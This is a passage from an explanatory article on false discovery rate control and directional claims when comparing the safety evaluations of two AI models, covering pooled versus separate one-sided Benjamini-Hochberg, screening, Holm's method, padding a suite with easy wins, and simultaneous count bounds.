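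When the new model is better in most categories, the list of regressions is unreliable. By the same arithmetic with the directions swapped, at least one category looks significantly less safe in 46% of analyses, even though none is. In those analyses, a journalist or regulator who quotes only the regressions raises a false alarm. The developer may then spend weeks retraining the model to fix a problem it doesn't have, or a cautious customer may stay with the older, less safe model.

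This second error can occur even when a developer publishes all its findings. Suppose it reports 60 improvements and one regression, and states the 5% rate. That rate applies to the 61 findings together, but not to the regression by itself, which readers naturally look at separately. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra similarly lists several gains and one loss. If an overview like that rested on pooled two-sided BH, the loss would be the result with the weakest protection against error. This is awkward because developers usually, and rightly, get credit for candour when they admit to a loss.

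Winkler and colleagues describe how the mistake might happen in brain imaging. A researcher uses two-sided tests, with a strict q of 0.01, to look for links between a laboratory measure and the thickness of the cortex. Most of the links are positive, as expected, but some are negative. The researcher writes up the negative ones as a new discovery and concludes that only about 1% of them are false, but the true proportion could be anything from 0 to 100%. A casual reader would see nothing wrong, because two-sided tests and a strict q look like signs of care.

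### How large the error was in simulations

Winkler and colleagues measured the failure in simulated data, where they knew which effects were real. Each simulated image had 2,000 tests. For each test, they drew a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then added or subtracted 3 if the test had a real effect. In a safety comparison with a standard error of 0.91 points, like the 600-prompt example, this effect would be a difference of about 2.7 points. They repeated each set-up 2,000 times with q = 0.05. A positive finding counted as false unless the test had a real positive effect, and likewise for negative findings.

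They ran pooled two-sided tests with BH and with BKY, a more powerful variant that Benjamini, Krieger and Yekutieli devised. BKY uses the findings so far to estimate how many ties there are, and loosens its thresholds to match. These are the average false discovery proportions for independent tests:

| Tests with real effects | BH, side with more effects | BH, other side | BKY, side with more effects | BKY, other side |
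|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% one way, none the other | 1.9–2.1% | 99.6–99.9% | 2.3–2.5% | 100.0% |
| 40% one way, 10% the other | 1.7% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| 25% each way | 2.5–2.7% (both sides) | | 4.2–4.4% (both sides) | |

In the first row, the error rate over both directions together was 3.8 to 4.0% with BH, so the procedure was working as intended. On the side without real effects, where every finding is false, the error rate was close to 100%. A rate of 99.6% means that 0.4% of the repetitions had no finding on that side and counted as zero.

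The rate is so close to 100% partly because the family is large. With 1,500 ties, an average repetition produces about six false findings on the empty side, so there is almost always at least one. By the same arithmetic, the rate would be a little under 30% in a family of 100 comparisons with the same proportions and effect sizes. That lower rate is more relevant to a typical safety report, although a developer that tests every harm category in twenty languages could easily have 2,000 comparisons.

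The second row is perhaps closer to an ordinary model release, with real changes in both directions but many more in one. BH's error rate on the minority side was 6.0%, slightly above the 5% limit. The rough rule also gives 6% (0.025 × 0.5 × 4.8), since half of the tests were ties and about one finding in 4.8 was on the minority side. BKY did worse, at 9.9%, because its looser thresholds let more ties through. An analyst who switches to BKY to detect more real differences should also expect more errors on the minority side.

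When the effects were balanced, neither procedure exceeded 5% in either direction. Under the complete null, each side's rate with BH was about 2.8%. Pooled two-sided BH can therefore be safe for directional claims, but nobody knows the true balance of effects beforehand, and the developer may be the only one who sees the balance of findings afterwards.

Winkler and colleagues also applied the pooled correction to real brain scans of people taking part in a gambling task. Most of the signal was negative, but a few positive areas were significant. These disappeared when each direction had its own correction. The researchers suggest that the positive areas may have appeared only because the negative signal was so strong, but they could not check this with real data.

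The simulations use only p-values and signs, so the same failure should occur in safety comparisons that meet the same conditions. It should be milder where few prompts separate two models, because only a few p-values are then possible and ties are less likely to become findings than the cut-off suggests. If each of the 40 ties in the 60-regression example had ten discordant prompts, only splits of 9 to 1 and 10 to 0 would meet a cut-off of 0.031. The chance of a false "safer" finding on a given tie would fall from 1.5% to 1.1%, and about 35% of analyses would contain at least one, instead of 46%.

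### If two models are never exactly equal

All of these calculations assume that some comparisons are exact ties. Tukey (1991), in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*, argued that the effects of any two things are "always different – in some decimal place". In the same passage, which Guo and Romano quote, he called it foolish to ask whether two effects differ. He thought the useful question was whether we can tell the direction of the difference from the data. On this view, the 40 ties do not exist, and a "safer" finding is wrong only if the new model is actually less safe.

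The objection seems right about language models, because two models with different weights will almost never have exactly the same unsafe rate over all possible prompts. If one responds unsafely to 1.00% of prompts and the other to 1.01%, the first is safer.

But this only halves the one-direction FDR. Suppose the 40 ties are instead real differences too small to affect the p-values noticeably, 20 in favour of each model, and the other 60 comparisons are still large regressions. BH's cut-off remains about 0.031, and a "safer" finding still appears in about 46% of analyses. Each such finding has an even chance of being right, because its direction is due to chance. The one-direction FDR is therefore about 23%, still more than four times the stated limit.

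More than half of the "safer" findings may be wrong, because whatever made the new model worse in 60 categories probably made it slightly worse in most of the others too. If 30 of the 40 small differences are regressions, three-quarters of the "safer" findings are wrong and the rate is about 35%. Most of the small differences could instead be improvements, but that seems less likely for a model that got worse in every category where the difference was large enough to measure.

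An analyst who accepts Tukey's premise that there are no exact ties might make matters worse by using Guo and Romano's procedure. Without exact ties, only one direction can be wrong for each comparison, so the bound on the directional FDR drops to half of q. As Leung and Tran describe it, the procedure therefore runs BH at 2q instead of q, which keeps the directional FDR within q as long as every true difference is nonzero. In the example with 40 tiny differences, split evenly, running BH at 0.10 would raise the cut-off to about 0.063. A "safer" finding would then appear in about 72% of analyses, and half of those findings would be wrong, even though the directional FDR over both directions would be only 2%.

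A "safer" finding can also have the right direction but greatly overstate the improvement. To meet a cut-off of 0.031, an observed difference must be at least 2.16 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.91 points, that is an apparent improvement of about 2 points or more. If the true improvement is 0.01 points, the developer would overstate it by a factor of about 200 or more. Most readers of a safety report take "safer" to mean safer by an amount that matters. By that standard, the tiny differences count as ties again, and every "safer" finding in the 60-regression example is false.

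## Testing each direction separately, with and without screening

Under pooled two-sided BH, findings in one direction loosen the cut-off for the other. The natural fix is to correct each direction separately. The 2007 genetics paper *Leveraging Hierarchical Population Structure in Discrete Association Studies* had already pointed out that merging positive and negative associations makes results in the sparser direction look too reliable and tends to lose real ones in the richer direction. Winkler and colleagues tested two ways of separating the directions, each with and without an extra screening step.

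### The procedures

*Separate one-sided BH* uses two p-values for every comparison:

1. Collect the one-sided p-values for "safer" from all m comparisons and apply BH to them at level q.
2. Collect the one-sided p-values for "less safe" from the same m comparisons and apply BH to them at level q.

*Split-by-sign BH* keeps the two-sided p-values and groups the comparisons by which model looked safer. Tian, Liang and Li (2025), in *A powerful procedure that controls the false discovery rate with directional information*, trace it to a 2014 proposal by Orr and colleagues.

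1. Put the comparisons where the new model scored better in one family and those where it scored worse in another.
2. Apply BH at level q to each family, dividing by the number of comparisons in that family instead of by m.

*Screened families* is an addition to either method. It comes from Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, who had studies with many families in mind, such as one family of tests for each region of the brain. Winkler and colleagues applied it to just two families, one for each direction:

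1. Form the two families by either of the methods above.
2. Apply BH at level q to each family. A family passes the screen if it has at least one finding.
3. If both families pass, keep their findings. If only one passes, apply BH to it again at q/2 and keep what survives. If neither passes, declare nothing.

With more than two families, the level in step 3 is q times the share of families that pass.

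### The ten comparisons again

The new model did better in six of the ten harm categories. The table gives the p-values for those six and the thresholds under both methods, at q = 0.05 and at the halved level of 0.025.

| Rank among S | One-sided p-value | Separate one-sided, 0.05 | Separate one-sided, 0.025 | Two-sided p-value | Split-by-sign, 0.05 | Split-by-sign, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
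| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.004 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0.012 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.018 | 0.0333 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.0150 | 0.63 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 |

The one-sided family also contains the four L categories, but their p-values for "safer" range from 0.56 to 0.988, far above any threshold. At 0.05, both methods keep the same four "safer" findings as pooled two-sided BH.

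Neither method keeps the "less safe" finding. Pooled BH kept it because its two-sided p-value of 0.024 ranked fifth, behind four findings that favoured the new model, and the fifth threshold was 0.025. In its own direction it ranks first, so its threshold is lower. Its one-sided p-value of 0.012 exceeds the threshold of 0.005, and under split-by-sign BH its two-sided p-value of 0.024 exceeds the threshold of 0.0125. The other L p-values also exceed their thresholds.

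Only the S family passes the screen, so screening halves the level at which that family is tested, to 0.025. Separate one-sided BH still keeps all four findings, though the fourth p-value, 0.009, is only just below its threshold of 0.010. Split-by-sign BH keeps three, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is above its threshold of 0.0167.

The correction removes the critic's claim and leaves the developer's list almost unchanged. This fits the earlier rough estimates that, in the worst case, about 3% of the developer's list and 12.5% of the critic's would be false. A developer who makes this correction should still publish the 0.024 result, since the regression may well be real.

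### Why separation works

In the "safer" family, a comparison where the new model is actually much worse has a one-sided p-value close to 1. It will almost never be a finding, so it can't raise the rank of any other comparison, but it still counts towards m and so keeps the thresholds strict.

In the earlier example with 60 large regressions and 40 ties, each tie adds q/100 to the false discovery rate of the "safer" family, and the regressions add practically nothing. With q = 0.05, the total is 40 × 0.05/100, or 2%. Because every "safer" finding in that example is false, 2% is also the chance of getting at least one. Under pooled two-sided BH, that chance was about 46%.

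Split-by-sign BH lowers the figure to 5%. Its "better" family consists of about twenty ties, and BH applied to a family of ties produces a finding 5% of the time. The regressions are no longer in the family, so they don't make the thresholds stricter.

Testing each direction separately makes the longer list, the "less safe" findings, slightly less reliable. The cut-off for regressions is then a one-sided p-value of about 0.031, equivalent to 0.061 two-sided, which is twice the pooled cut-off. About 2% of the "less safe" findings are false instead of 1%, still well within the limit.

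The simulations by Winkler and colleagues show the same pattern. These are the average false discovery proportions with BH at 5% and independent tests:

| Method | 25% of effects one way, none the other: empty side | 10% and 40%: minority side | 10% and 40%: majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled two-sided | 99.6–99.9% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Separate one-sided | 4.2–4.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Split-by-sign | 5.1–5.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

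After separation, the false discovery rate in each family is roughly q times the share of ties in that family, which accounts for most of these numbers. In the 10% and 40% case, half of the tests are ties, so separate one-sided BH should give 2.5% on both sides. The split-by-sign family on the minority side has 200 real effects and about 500 ties, which gives 5% × 500/700, or 3.6%.

Testing each direction separately makes misleading lists rarer, but in the 60-regression example every finding on a "safer" list is still false. Benjamini and Bogomolov show that no method can fix this in general. If a family contains only ties and someone looks at it because it has a finding, all its findings are false, however strict the test.

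### Small effects and the choice of sign

One-sided BH treats a "safer" finding as false if the new model is equally safe or less safe, so the analyst doesn't have to assume exact ties. Gao, Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Simultaneous false discovery rate control in location families*, prove that the same procedure limits serious errors much more strictly. For normally distributed statistics and q = 0.05, their formula implies that, on average, the new model is worse by at least one standard error (0.91 percentage points in the 600-prompt example) in at most 0.4% of findings.

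The formula gives a higher worst-case rate if a reader also counts a "safer" finding as false when the true improvement is half a standard error or less. With 100 comparisons, that rate is between 23% and 26%. It occurs when all 100 true improvements are exactly half a standard error. A developer who wants to claim improvements that matter should therefore build a margin into the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues offer a version of BH that limits several such rates at once, for example to 10% for findings with no improvement and 5% for findings where safety got noticeably worse.

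Split-by-sign BH needs a further justification because the analyst uses the same data to choose the direction and to test it. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, explain that the analyst can correct for this choice by doubling the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which gives the two-sided p-value. This works for normally distributed statistics but can fail for statistics with very heavy tails.

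Safety tests with few discordant prompts raise a smaller problem. If two models are equally safe and ten prompts are discordant, they split 5 to 5 about a quarter of the time. An evenly split comparison has no sign, so it belongs to neither family in the method as Winkler and colleagues describe it. Among the remaining comparisons that favour the new model, a split of 9 to 1 or better occurs 2.8% of the time, but the two-sided p-value for a 9 to 1 split is 0.021. The p-values are therefore slightly too small. Putting every evenly split comparison in both families, with a p-value of 1, solves this. Separate one-sided BH doesn't have the problem because it doesn't sort comparisons by sign.

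### The doubled risk when nothing has changed

When the two models tie on everything, testing each direction separately keeps the false discovery rate in each direction within the stated 5%, but the rate over both directions together is nearly twice that. Each family produces a false finding in 5% of analyses, so if we treat the families as independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. In the simulations by Winkler and colleagues, it was 9.1% for both methods.

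The doubling mostly disappears when there are many findings. The false share of the combined list is a weighted average of the false shares in the two directions, so if both are near or below 5%, the combined share is too. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, proved that for a Bayesian version of the false discovery rate, separate analyses at level q also keep the combined rate at q. When the models tie everywhere, however, most analyses have no findings, and in the few that do, the direction with the false finding gets all the weight. In simulations where a quarter of the tests had real effects, all in one direction, the combined rate under separate one-sided BH was only 3.8 to 4.0%.

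Tian and colleagues write that it is unclear whether split-by-sign BH controls the combined rate, and that simulations by Orr and colleagues showed some excess. Doubling may be part of the reason. Tian and colleagues devised an alternative that allows a different cut-off in each direction and provably keeps the combined rate within q. Pooled two-sided BH offers the same kind of guarantee, which doesn't protect a reader who sees only one direction. At 5%, their procedure also can't declare any findings unless there are at least 20, which rules it out for many safety reports.

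Brain-imaging researchers had already debated this doubling of the false positive rate in a simpler setting. In *A tail of two sides*, Chen, Cox and colleagues (2019) objected to the common practice of running separate one-sided tests for increases and decreases, each at 5%, without correcting for running both. This raises the chance of a false positive somewhere in the brain from the intended 5% to 10%. They recommended two-sided tests unless a researcher can justify a one-sided test.

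That advice works for methods like Holm's, whose error control also holds within each direction. With BH, a two-sided test avoids the doubling but brings back the much larger error in the minority direction. Paul Taylor co-wrote both this paper and the later one with Winkler, so the two are probably best read as warnings about different mistakes.

Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) accepted the objection in *Reply to Chen et al* and ran two one-sided tests at 2.5% each. Methods that relied on distributional approximations performed worse than they had in a single test at 5%, because small inaccuracies matter more at stricter levels and had two chances to cause an error. Permutation tests, which get p-values by reshuffling the data, still performed well. This favours exact tests for safety comparisons, such as the exact McNemar test, because BH thresholds for a hundred comparisons are already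 very small.

Rubin, in *one sided tests*, argues instead that a researcher who tests two directional hypotheses with two one-sided tests should not halve the significance level. This is reasonable if each claim stands alone, because someone who only asks whether the new model is safer faces a 5% risk of a false positive, whatever else the developer tested. It is less reasonable if the developer will use the safety report to announce whichever direction produces a significant result.

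### What screening guarantees

Screening corrects for the doubled chance of a false finding. When the models tie on every evaluation, usually neither family has a finding. If one family does, screening lowers its level to 0.025, which removes about half of these false alarms. In the simulations, the chance of any false finding fell from 9.1% to 5.2%, close to the intended 5%.

The screen alone would not remove any findings here, because a family passes exactly when it already has a finding at 0.05. False findings fall only because the families that pass are tested at a lower level. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example without that lower level. They considered 100 families of two ties each, selected every family with a p-value below 0.05, and tested the selected families at 0.05 with Bonferroni's method. The error rate averaged over the selected families was 51%.

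Under their theorem, the false discovery proportion, averaged over the selected families, has an expected value of at most q. In a report with 60 correct "less safe" findings and one false "safer" finding, the proportion over all findings is 1/61, or 1.6%, but the average over the two directions is (0% + 100%)/2, or 50%. The average gives the short list as much weight as the long one, so it reveals a problem that the ordinary false discovery rate hides. For pooled two-sided BH in the 60-regression example, the average over directions is about 24%.

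But the limit applies to the average and does not by itself limit the rate in each direction. If both directions always passed, a rate of 10% in one and 0% in the other would satisfy it. With the procedures here, the separate BH corrections protect each direction, and screening leaves them in place or makes them stricter. In the 60-regression example, the chance of a false "safer" finding is 2% with or without screening. The "less safe" family always passes, so whenever the "safer" family has a false finding, both have passed and the level stays at 0.05.

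The theorem also assumes that the families are independent. Split-by-sign families are independent if the comparisons are, since each comparison with a nonzero difference belongs to only one family. The two one-sided families are not, because every comparison appears in both, once with p and once with about 1 − p. Winkler and colleagues argue that this dependence does little harm because when one of the two p-values is small enough to matter, the other is far too large to affect the screen. Their simulations support this. They recommend split-by-sign families with screening.

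### How many real differences each method finds

Winkler and colleagues also measured power, the share of real effects that each method found. These figures are for BH with independent tests:

| Method | Effects in 25% of tests, all one way | 10% and 40%: minority side | 10% and 40%: majority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled two-sided | 65.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Separate one-sided | 77.6% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
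| Split-by-sign | 73.6% | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Separate one-sided, screened | 65.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
| Split-by-sign, screened | 61.9% | 68.9% | 79.0% |

When all the effects go one way, testing each direction separately raises power from 65.5% to 77.6%, but screening removes nearly all of that gain. The paper's remark that the two-stage procedure "does not sacrifice power" compared with the unscreened versions holds only when both directions pass the screen, as they did with effects in 10% and 40% of the tests. The level then stays at 0.05. When only one direction passes, the level halves and power falls.

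The screened figure is almost the same as the pooled one because one-sided BH at q/2 applies the same thresholds to the two-sided p-values as pooled BH does. It counts ranks within one direction, but these match the pooled ranks when the other direction has no findings. A developer who moves from pooled two-sided BH to screened one-sided BH therefore gives up very little in this case.

The results on the minority side are more worrying, because when a new model is better in most categories, its regressions are on that side. Of the 200 real effects there, pooled two-sided BH found about 159, split-by-sign BH 138 and separate one-sided BH 124. Testing each direction separately therefore prevents false alarms but also misses more real regressions. Pooled BH found more of them only because effects on the majority side loosened its cut-off.

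The size of this loss is a little uncertain. Pooled two-sided BH should have the same power on both sides, because it uses the same cut-off in both directions and the simulated effects were equally large, but the table shows 79.4% and 75.8%. A direct calculation from the stated set-up gives about 74% on each side for pooled BH. On the minority side, it gives 60% for separate one-sided BH and 66% for split-by-sign, which puts the loss of power from separate one-sided testing at about 14 points instead of 17.

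Split-by-sign BH does better than separate one-sided BH on the minority side because it divides by a smaller number of tests. In the simulation, the minority family had about 700 tests, while the one-sided family had all 2,000, so the split-by-sign cut-off was looser even after its p-values were doubled. On the majority side, the family had about 1,300 tests, too many to offset the doubling, so separate one-sided BH did better.

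Using BKY instead of BH within each split-by-sign family recovered some of the lost power. Power rose to 73.0% on the minority side, with an error rate of 4.5%, and to 90.7% on the majority side, with an error rate of 4.2%. When the directions are tested separately, how much BKY loosens its thresholds depends only on findings in the same direction.

### If the reporter chooses the direction after looking

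The limits so far apply when the reader or the developer fixed the direction beforehand. For single tests, Hales (2024) similarly argues in *One-tailed tests* that a one-sided test has the same false-positive rate as a two-sided one, and more power if the predicted direction is correct, but only if the researcher registered the prediction in advance. A developer who has publicly committed to reporting the "safer" family can therefore use the full 5% for it.

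Suppose instead that the developer runs separate one-sided BH at level q in both directions, looks at the results, and publishes one list. The two lists have false discovery proportions F₁ and F₂. Neither can be negative, so whichever list the developer publishes, its proportion is at most F₁ + F₂. This bound holds in every repetition, so it also holds on average. F₁ and F₂ each have an expected value of at most q, so the expected proportion in the published list is at most 2q.

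The argument holds for any way of choosing which direction to report, including a deliberately misleading one. It requires each direction's false discovery rate to be at most q, which pooled two-sided BH does not ensure. Testing each direction at q/2 brings the total back to q. Benjamini and Bogomolov state the general version, that dividing q by the number of families keeps the expected proportion of false discoveries in the worst family within q.

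The rate can come close to the bound. It is about 9.8% if the models tie on every evaluation and the developer publishes whichever direction has a finding. In the 60-regression example, the rate is about 4% for a developer who publishes the "safer" list whenever there is one and the "less safe" list otherwise.

Screening doesn't replace testing each direction at the fixed level q/2. In a set of 100 comparisons with one very large improvement, one very large regression and 98 ties, both families always pass the screen, so both are tested at the full 5%. Each list contains one correct finding and occasionally a false one. A developer who always publishes the longer list picks the one with more false findings, and the false discovery rate rises to about 9%.

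The stricter level reduces power where findings are already scarce. By the same direct calculation as before, with real effects in 40% of the tests on the majority side and 10% on the minority side, separate one-sided BH at 0.025 finds about 71% of the majority-side effects and 49% of the minority-side effects. If the regressions are on the minority side, the developer misses about half of them.

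The two levels don't have to be equal, because the bound is their sum. A developer could fix 1% for "safer" and 4% for "less safe" before testing, and the published list would still have a false discovery rate of at most 5%. In the simulated case, this would find about 57% of the regressions instead of 49%, and about 56% of the improvements instead of 71%. That may be a sensible trade for a safety report, since a missed regression can hurt users, while a missed improvement mostly means the developer has one fewer improvement to report.

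## Choosing which categories, benchmarks or rival models to report

A separate correction for each direction protects readers who see every "safer" finding. But a press release usually mentions only some of them, perhaps three harm categories out of thirty, or the one competitor that customers have heard of. Separating the directions doesn't correct for this selection, because the omitted findings may all point the same way as the reported ones.

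### Why part of a list can have a higher error rate

Holm's method, like any method that limits the familywise error rate, lets people report whichever findings they like without losing its guarantee. If the full list has at most a 5% chance of containing any false findings, so does any part of it, because every error in the part is also in the full list. Winkler and colleagues trace this observation to Finner and Roters (2001) and to Goeman and Solari (2014), who named it the *subsetting property*. FDR control lacks this property. Dropping correct findings from a list while keeping the false ones raises the share that are false, and the original analysis puts no limit on how far.

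Winkler and colleagues illustrate the mistake with an imagined trial of a drug for multiple sclerosis. Brain scans of treated patients show less damage around the ventricles, as the investigator hoped, but the changes near the cortex are mostly increases in damage. The investigator controlled the FDR at 5% over the whole brain, and wrongly concludes that no more than 5% of the changes near the cortex are false positives. A critic who quotes one harm category from a safety report makes the same mistake by assuming that the FDR limit for the whole report applies to that category.

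Reports often print an FDR-adjusted p-value beside each result, meaning the smallest q at which the procedure would keep it. This encourages people to quote results one at a time. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, warns that a comparison's adjusted value also depends on the rest of the list. If a benchmark's raw p-value of 0.04 is the smallest in a family of ten, its adjusted value under BH can be as high as 0.40. Adding ninety comparisons with tiny p-values lowers the adjusted value to 0.044 or less, although the benchmark's own result has not changed.

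A better FDR method can't remove the problem entirely. As Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Finner and Roters showed that a method controlling the FDR in every part of its list at once must also control the familywise error rate. If a list contains a false finding, someone can quote that finding alone, so the false share in the worst part of the list is 100%. If the list contains no false findings, that share is 0. Its average across lists therefore stays within 5% only if at most 5% of lists contain an error. A developer who wants to quote findings freely has to accept the familywise standard.

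### Padding a suite with easy wins

Finner and Roters also described how researchers can, intentionally or not, "cheat with FDR". One way is to add comparisons whose results are a foregone conclusion. In this invented example, a developer wants to make claims about ten harm categories in which the new model is no safer than the old one. The developer adds 90 comparisons that the new model is certain to win, such as attacks that are known to work on the old model and that the new model was specifically trained to resist. It then runs separate one-sided BH on all 100 comparisons.

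The 90 wins take the first 90 ranks, so BH compares the next p-value with 91 × 0.05/100, or 0.0455. The ten doubtful categories therefore face almost no correction. The chance that at least one of them comes out "safer" is 1 − 0.9545^10, or about 37%, compared with 5% if the developer had tested the ten alone.

The FDR among all the "safer" findings is only 0.5%, because each analysis produces, on average, about 0.5 false findings and 90 correct ones. The developer can truthfully say that it controlled the error rate at 5% for "safer" findings, and then put the one surprising category in the headline.

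The next table shows the chance of at least one false "safer" finding among the ten doubtful categories as the number of easy wins grows.

| Easy wins added | Separate one-sided BH | Pooled two-sided BH | Holm, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 24% | 13% | 5% |
| 30 | 33% | 18% | 5% |
| 90 | 37% | 21% | 5% |
| 990 | 40% | 22% | 5% |

Ten easy wins already do most of the damage. With 990, the chance is the same as with no correction at all.

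Separating the directions makes this problem worse. Separation helped in the earlier example with 60 regressions because it moved the large differences out of the family that contained the doubtful claims. Here the large differences and the doubtful claims are in the same direction, so they stay in the same family, and the one-sided cut-off is twice as loose as the pooled one. Screening the two directions brings the figure down to about 21%, because usually only the "safer" family passes and the developer then retests it at 2.5%.

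Weak competitors have the same effect as easy benchmarks. Suppose the developer compares its model with ten competitors in ten harm categories. Nine are much less safe in every category, and the tenth is exactly as safe. That again makes 90 easy wins and ten ties, so the developer has about a 37% chance of wrongly claiming to beat the tenth competitor in at least one category, and that competitor is probably the one customers are considering. The 37% figure treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly right because they all involve the same new model.

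### Fixing the families in advance

One remedy is to put the easy wins and the doubtful comparisons in separate families. Before seeing any results, the developer groups the comparisons by harm category and direction, then applies the screening method to all the groups. Winkler and colleagues suggest the equivalent for the drug trial, with one family for each combination of brain region and sign.

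Suppose the 100 comparisons cover ten categories with ten benchmarks each. The new model wins every benchmark in nine categories and ties on every benchmark in the tenth. Nine of the 20 families always pass the screen. If the "safer" family of the tied category also passes, ten have passed, and the developer retests each at 0.05 × 10/20, or 0.025. The chance of a false "safer" finding in the tied category falls from 37% to about 2.5%.

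This works only if the easy wins are concentrated in their own categories. If every category has nine easy benchmarks and one doubtful one, all ten "safer" families pass, and the doubtful benchmark ranks tenth out of ten within each family. Its cut-off is then the full 0.025, and the chance that at least one of the ten doubtful benchmarks comes out "safer" is about 22%. The suite still has 90 easy wins and ten ties, so a reader needs to know what each category contains as well as the number of categories. Very small families don't help either. As Winkler and colleagues point out, a family of one test has nothing to correct within it, and the multiple testing problem then comes from the number of families.

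The guarantee also applies only to an average over the families that pass, so every "safer" finding in a single quoted category may be false. With ten clear wins and ten ties among 20 categories, at least one tied category yields a false "safer" finding in about 14% of analyses, although the average over passing families stays well within 5% because the clear wins dilute it. A developer who highlights progress in the hardest category may therefore be highlighting a false finding.

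To single out one family, the developer can divide q by the number of families instead of screening, just as it can halve q to choose between two directions. It then has to quote the chosen family's whole list. With 40 families, each is tested at a level of 0.00125. In the example with 20 categories, the chance of a false "safer" finding in any tied category falls to about 1.2%.

### Letting anyone quote any finding

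Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however many easy wins the developer adds. Once the 90 wins have been found significant, it divides 0.05 by the remaining ten comparisons, just as it would if only those ten had been tested. The 5% limit also covers any selection of findings from the list, so a journalist can quote only the one regression.

Heller and Solari set out several versions for directional claims. The safest applies Holm's method to both one-sided p-values from every comparison together, and it is valid however the comparisons depend on one another. In the ten-category example, this means 20 p-values with cut-offs of 0.05/20, 0.05/19 and so on. The two strongest "safer" results, at 0.0005 and 0.002, meet their cut-offs of 0.0025 and 0.0026. The third, at 0.006, is well above its cut-off of 0.0028.

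A procedure from Guo and Romano has cut-offs about twice as large at the top of the list and more than twice as large further down, but it supports a weaker claim in one direction. It divides the comparisons into "safer" and "not safer", where "not safer" includes equally safe. Because exactly one of these is true for each comparison, the procedure has fewer possible errors to control. Its third cut-off is 0.05/8.05, or 0.0062, so it also keeps the result at 0.006. However, it requires independent comparisons and p-values that remain valid after the analyst has picked the direction.

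Holm's correction reduces power, especially with a long list. On a test with a standard error of 0.91 points, as in the 600-prompt example, the new model would have to score about 3.0 points better to meet Holm's first one-sided cut-off in a family of 100. Without correction, 1.5 points would be enough. Many real improvements and regressions are between these two sizes.

### Counting the improvements without naming them

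A developer can sometimes say how many comparisons favour the new model even when the evidence can't show which ones. As Hemerik explains, a traditional procedure hands the analyst a list and leaves little freedom to explore the same data afterwards. A newer approach gives a lower limit on the number of real differences in every possible set of comparisons, and with high probability all these limits are correct at once. Heller and Solari extended it to directions:

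1. For each comparison, take the direction that the data favour and the two-sided p-value.
2. For every possible group of comparisons, test the hypothesis that all the chosen directions in the group are wrong. Fisher's method does this by multiplying the p-values together, so several fairly small ones can add up to strong evidence.
3. Reject a group only if the test also rejects every larger group that contains it.
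4. To find the limit for a set of comparisons that favour one model, find the largest group within the set that step 3 did not reject. Subtract its size from the size of the set.

Software can use shortcuts to avoid testing every group. In the ten-category example, six categories favoured the new model. Among these six, the largest group that Fisher's method does not reject at the 5% level contains the three categories with two-sided p-values of 0.018, 0.20 and 0.63. The new model is therefore safer in at least three of the six, with 95% confidence. However, the analyst can identify only one of them, the category with a p-value of 0.001. With Simes's method, another way of combining p-values, the analyst can identify two categories but can conclude only that the new model is safer in at least two. The analyst has to decide in advance whether to use Fisher's method for the higher minimum count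 or Simes's method to identify more categories.

Heller and Solari also offer a refined version that, like Guo and Romano's procedure, separates "safer" from "not safer". Applied to the same ten categories, it finds that the new model is safer in at least three and at most nine. The upper limit comes from the four categories where the new model looked worse. None of those four results was significant under separate one-sided BH, but their combined p-value is 0.047, which is low enough to rule out a claim that all ten categories improved. The developer still can't say which category failed to improve.

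Their largest real example is a set of studies of 56 American schools that had switched to a calendar with shorter, more frequent breaks. With Fisher's method, the refined version showed that achievement rose in at least 10 and at most 53 of the schools, and identified four schools individually. An FDR procedure made more discoveries, 12 positive and 4 not positive, but counting them doesn't yield a confidence statement. A developer with the same p-values from 56 benchmarks could write: "With 95% confidence, the new model is safer on at least 10 and at most 53 of these 56 benchmarks."

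Because the limits hold for every set at once, a reader can pick the set after seeing the data. A school could check the limit for the eight benchmarks that matter to teenagers, and a bank could check the one for fraud, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. Readers can also use the limits to detect padding. "Safer on at least 90 of 100" would be true of the padded suite, but the limit for the ten doubtful categories alone would be zero in at least 95% of analyses. The comparisons must be independent, or the combining test must allow for dependence between them. The developer also has to publish all the p-values so that readers can compute limits for their own sets.

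### Declaring the selection rule

A developer may know in advance how it will shorten its list of findings, but not which ones will remain. It might plan to report only the strongest benchmark in each category, or only the most specific kind of harm. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, call such a rule a filter and show how to build it into BH.

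Their main case is a tree of diseases, where researchers test both general diagnoses and the specific ones under them. They often run BH and then keep only the most specific findings on each branch. But a specific diagnosis is more likely to have no real association, so this tends to throw out correct findings and keep false ones. In their small illustration, this filtering raises the share of false findings from one in six to one in three. Safety categories often form a similar tree, from violence to weapons to explosives.

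Their procedure, Focused BH, applies the filter before settling on a cut-off:

1. For each candidate cut-off t, collect the comparisons with p-values at or below t and apply the filter to them.
2. Multiply t by the total number of comparisons and divide by the number that survive the filter. This is a cautious estimate of the false share.
3. Choose the largest t for which the estimate is at most q, and report the survivors.

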